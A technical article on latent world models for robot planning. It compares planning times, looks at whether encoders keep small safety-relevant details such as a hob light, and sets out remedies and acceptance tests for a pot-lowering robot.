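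An engineer who wants pictures of predicted outcomes can decode just the 30 best candidates of the last round, which takes 150 milliseconds. But some models have to decode images to make predictions. *CST-WM* (2026), a paper on a model for visual tracking, times navigation models with a procedure that, for each new state, encodes recent frames, generates the state by repeated denoising and decodes the result. In such a model, decoding is part of c, so the planner can't skip it.

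The model *Valdi* (2026) generates latent states by repeated denoising, so its planning time also grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. With a single step, it produces more than ten plans a second on one consumer GPU.

The planning time per action is T divided by the number of actions the robot carries out before it plans again. In their main tests, Maes and colleagues carried out all five steps of each plan before making a new one, so the planning time per step was a fifth of T. V-JEPA 2-AC plans again after every action, which takes more time per action but lets the robot respond sooner if somebody switches the ring on.

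### Measured planning times

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action on one GPU. Cosmos, a video-generating model adapted to the same robot, took 4 minutes, even though it tried only a tenth as many candidates. V-JEPA 2-AC made 8,000 predictions at about 2 milliseconds each, and Cosmos made 800 at about 300 milliseconds each, so the latent model was about 150 times faster per prediction.

Latent models also differ greatly in planning speed. Maes and colleagues report that LeWM plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders and completes a plan in under a second. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, found that DINO-WM took about 75 times as long as LeWM at their largest search budget. In *WA-JEPA* (2026), DINO-WM took about 33 seconds per plan in two of three settings and 99 seconds in the other.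 If the 33-second plans used the usual 15,000 predictions, each prediction took about 2.2 milliseconds. Dividing by 75 gives about 0.03 milliseconds per prediction for LeWM.

With these figures, sampling eight futures would raise LeWM's planning time from about 0.45 to 3.6 seconds per plan, and DINO-WM's from 33 seconds to more than 4 minutes. A remedy that is practical in a small model can therefore be too slow in a large one.

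Times from different papers are only roughly comparable. *DDP-WM* (2026) reports that DINO-WM takes 12 seconds per decision on a navigation task called Wall, while *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* reports 24 seconds. Differences in hardware or search settings could explain the gap. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. On PushT, DDP-WM cut the time per decision from DINO-WM's 120 seconds to 16, while success rose from 90% to 98%. Planning with a detailed latent state therefore doesn't have to be as slow as it is with DINO-WM.

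Longer planning does not make up for a weaker model. In *Beyond a single latent space*, LeWM succeeded in 40% of distant-goal trials at all four search budgets. A model with two latent spaces reached 90% with its smallest budget, which took about 92 milliseconds of planning per environment step.

Planning time also affects safety when a detail can change without the robot doing anything. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each second that somebody switches the ring on. The chance that this happens during planning is about 0.05% if planning takes half a second, 1.6% if it takes 16 seconds, and 21% if it takes 4 minutes. A robot that plans slowly therefore has to check the light again when the plan is ready.

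### Putting the most predictive information first

A wide latent state can hold more detail, but the planner doesn't have to use all of it. In *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models*, Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues (2026) trained a version of LeWM, Adaptive LeWorldModel (ALeWM), to put the information most useful for prediction at the start of its latent state.

During training, an extra network chooses a length k. The predictor receives only the first k numbers of the latent state, with the rest set to zero, but must predict every number of the next latent state. The predictor receives early numbers more often than late ones, so training favours storing predictive information in the early numbers. A modified SIGReg requires less variation in the later numbers to allow for the zeros. For planning, the extra network chooses k based on the first image and the goal image, and the planner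 uses only the first k numbers to predict states and measure distance to the goal.

Achituve and colleagues compared ALeWM with LeWM models whose latent vector length they had tuned for each task. They tested models with latent vectors of up to 192 numbers on 200 episodes per task, with three training runs.

| Task | LeWM success | Numbers used | ALeWM success | Numbers used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
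| TwoRoom | 95.0% | 32 | 100.0% | 8 |
| PushT | 92.7% | 160 | 96.0% | 53 |
| Reacher | 84.5% | 160 | 85.8% | 49 |
| Cube | 72.3% | 96 | 79.0% | 16 |

Using fewer nonzero numbers doesn't by itself make planning faster here, because the vector keeps its full length. The benefit is a higher success rate, though the gain on Reacher is within the margin of error.

For the hob light, the important question is where this ordering would put it. Achituve and colleagues show that, for a fixed encoder and ideal predictors, the average prediction error is

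R₀ − Σ ρ_c Δ_c

where R₀ is the error without any latent input, Δ_c is the reduction in error from adding block c of the latent state, and ρ_c is the probability that k is large enough to include that block. Because ρ_c can only fall from one block to the next, the error is smallest when the blocks with the largest reductions come first. This assumes that moving a block doesn't change its Δ. They add that training isn't guaranteed to find this order.

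If a light flips with probability p at each step and is recorded with a variance of 1, knowing its present state reduces prediction error by (1 − 2p)². For a light that flips once in a hundred steps, the reduction is 0.96, which puts it near the front, just behind a pan that never moves. For a coin-toss light (p = 0.5), the reduction is 0, so it belongs at the end unless it helps to predict something else.

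Rarity also matters, because it lowers the light's variance. If the encoder records lit as +1 and dark as −1, the variance is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of images in which the light is lit. The variance is 1 when q is one half but only about 0.04 when q is 1%, so a light that is rarely lit moves towards the end of the order unless the encoder records it on a larger scale.

All this assumes that the encoder records the light. ALeWM still has to predict the whole next latent state, so a light set by a coin toss adds to the prediction error wherever the state records it, and training still favors dropping it. The weaker requirement for variation may also let the encoder put almost no information in the later numbers. The published tests don't show whether the encoder would keep the light, because in all four tasks the goal depends on things that the agent can move.

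If information about the light survives near the end of the latent vector, a planner that uses only the first 16 numbers will ignore it, but a classifier could still read it from the full latent state of the current image. An engineer should therefore probe both the first k numbers and the whole vector. Adding a separate term for the light would be better than including the entire vector in the goal distance. When Achituve and colleagues included the entire vector, success fell from 79.0% to 75.2% on Cube and from 85.8% to 83.5% on Reacher, and stayed the same on PushT.

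### The four remedies compared

| Remedy | What it restores | What it misses | Added cost, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variables and similar predictors | Distinct possible outcomes | Details that the encoder has dropped | Extra training; planning time multiplied by the number of samples |
| Auxiliary reconstruction | Visible details of the current image, even unpredictable ones | Details with little area or contrast | A decoder during training; nothing extra per prediction unless the latent state grows |
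| Training on rewards, tasks or language | Details on which the labels depend, however small | Details that no label has depended on | Labels and training, again for new goals |
| Checks on the camera image | A verdict on a detail that the planner can't detect | Results of actions not yet taken; details hidden from the camera or the judge | A judge's running time at each check; labels to measure its errors |

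Some remedies work better together than alone. For the coin-toss hob light, a pixel-averaged reconstruction loss needs a weight of about 12,500. Adding a latent variable with β = 0.1 lowers this to about 870, having the decoder redraw only a 32-by-32-pixel crop around the controls lowers it to 256, and doing both lowers it to about 18. A lower weight also gives the encoder less incentive to record other details, such as the pattern of a towel.

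Other combinations add work but no benefit. For example, sampling eight futures and drawing 15,000 pictures doesn't help when the encoder omits the light, so the probes should come first.

### When the detail is known and labels exist

The solution that takes the least work depends on whether the robot's actions affect the detail. They don't affect the hob light, so the robot can read it from the camera just before lowering the pot. With a fixed camera, a brightness threshold may be enough. This requires no change to the world model. The labels are used to set the threshold and measure its errors. The robot also needs a rule for what to do when the light is on, such as holding the pot in the air.

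If the robot's own action changes the detail, as when a pot might tip over, the planner needs to predict that change. The engineer should then use the labels to train the encoder, with a loss that makes the detail affect the goal distance. Hu and colleagues show why it isn't enough that a probe can read the detail. A direction in the latent state with variance λ adds 2λ on average to the squared distance between two random states. A probe can amplify a signal with a variance of 0.005, but that signal adds only 0.01 on average to the squared distance.

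Their method, SCALE, takes pairs of images from a training batch and computes two squared distances for each pair: x between the latent states and y between the labelled physical states. It then adds the loss

1 − correlation(x, y)

to LeWM's usual training. Average success rose on all five of their tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one of their planners. When they used the same labels to train a head that predicts the physical state, the labelled features became easy to read but the planning gains were less consistent. Neither version adds any computation during planning.

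*PhyLatent* also trains with physical-state labels. On Cube, with 100 candidates per round, its success rate was 75%, compared with 64% for LeWM. Each episode took about 10% longer, but that figure includes simulator time and other overheads as well as planning.

However, SCALE treats every labelled feature alike. If the labels cover ten standardised features, each contributes a tenth of the average squared distance, so the planner might still accept a tipped pot in exchange for a better-centred one. For a requirement that must hold, the engineer can add a penalty:

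goal distance + w × P(detail is wrong)

A small network estimates this probability from the predicted end state. In the worked budget, it runs on 3,000 end states per plan, which takes little time compared with the 15,000 predictions. The weight w should be large enough to outweigh any harmless change the robot might trade against the requirement.

### When the detail is known but labels are missing

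The first question is whether labels are hard to get. An engineer who stages pairs of photographs already knows the state of the light in each one, and a few hours of staging may take less work than designing a training method that needs no labels. Labels are harder to get when a person can't reliably judge the detail, or when it appears only in old recordings that are expensive to annotate.

In that case, the engineer should first probe the encoder's earlier layers on a few staged pairs. If one of them contains the detail, adding that layer to the latent state requires a new predictor but no retraining of the encoder, although the larger latent state may slow planning.

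If no layer contains the detail, the next option is a training decoder for the part of the image where the detail appears. The engineer needs to know where the detail is, but not its state. For a detail that moves around the image and changes often, a loss on image differences may work better. Since a decoder may have lowered LeWM's success on PushT, the engineer should also compare the old and new models on tasks that already worked.

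A vision-language model's verdicts can replace most of the labels, but a person still has to label enough images to measure its errors.

### When future goals are unknown

When goals are open-ended, the engineer can't list every detail to protect, so the encoder should keep a wide range of them. The engineer can use a broad pretrained encoder or train one with reconstruction of the current image, and should probe either one on a varied set of small details. Storing full-resolution images allows retraining later.

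The main drawback is likely to be planning time, because a broad encoder such as DINO-WM's can be dozens of times slower than LeWM. One compromise is to search with LeWM and score only its best plans with DINO-WM. At the speeds estimated above, LeWM would make 15,000 predictions for the search in about 0.45 seconds. DINO-WM would then score the 30 best five-step plans in about a third of a second, although smaller batches could run less efficiently.

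This works only if the 30 plans include a good one. A small model that doesn't represent the hob light could propose only ways of lowering the pot, so the planner should always add a few other kinds of plan, such as waiting or moving away.

A single model that adapts its latent state to every task would be a simpler solution, but it is not yet safe to assume that one can. ALeWM has a wide latent state and adjusts how much of it to use. When Achituve and colleagues trained one model on both Reacher and TwoRoom, its success rate was 85% on Reacher and only 36% on TwoRoom.

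Each new goal should be checked for details that the latent state may have discarded. For example, when the owner first asks the robot to unload the dishwasher after the cycle ends, somebody photographs the dishwasher with its light on and off, and a program probes the latent state for the difference. If the probe finds it, the engineer tests whether the goal distance also reflects the light. If not, the robot uses a camera check for the light or asks a person until a second encoder is ready.

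### Acceptance tests

The engineer needs to test the finished system on new staged scenes from days and lighting conditions not used in training. They should also repeat the probes on predicted states and compare the effect of a wrong light with that of harmless changes. If the planner is meant to account for the light, it must penalize a lit ring more than the largest position error the task allows.

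Tests of the whole robot should deliberately put the detail in the wrong state, in this case a lit ring. If the ring is lit in only one ordinary trial in ten, it takes about 590 ordinary trials to get 59 with a lit ring, but a person can stage those 59 directly. If the robot never lowers the pot in those 59 trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that its true error rate in such scenes is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without an error. These calculations assume independent trials, so 59 repetitions in the same kitchen and light are weaker evidence than 59 varied scenes.

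The robot should pass an equal number of trials with the ring off. Otherwise, a system that never lowers the pot would get a perfect score on the safety test.

The engineer should also test whether the repair has damaged existing abilities. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 96% to 86% requires about 125 trials each of the original and repaired versions. Running both from the same starting positions makes the comparison fairer. If the repair required retraining, the engineer should test several training runs, since a single run may be unusually good or bad.

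The engineer should also time the complete cycle on the robot's own hardware, including taking the picture, planning, checking and any retries. The slowest 1% of cycles matter more than the average when somebody might switch on the ring during a delay. In *CST-WM*, the time per action ranged from 1.4 to 267 seconds, depending on the search budget and hardware.

Finally, somebody should cover the light, move the camera and turn off the power meter, one at a time. In each case the robot should keep holding the pot and report that it can't tell whether the ring is off. A robot meant for open-ended goals needs the same test with a detail that nobody used in training, such as the dishwasher light. If it can't read that light reliably, it passes if it asks for help before opening the door.
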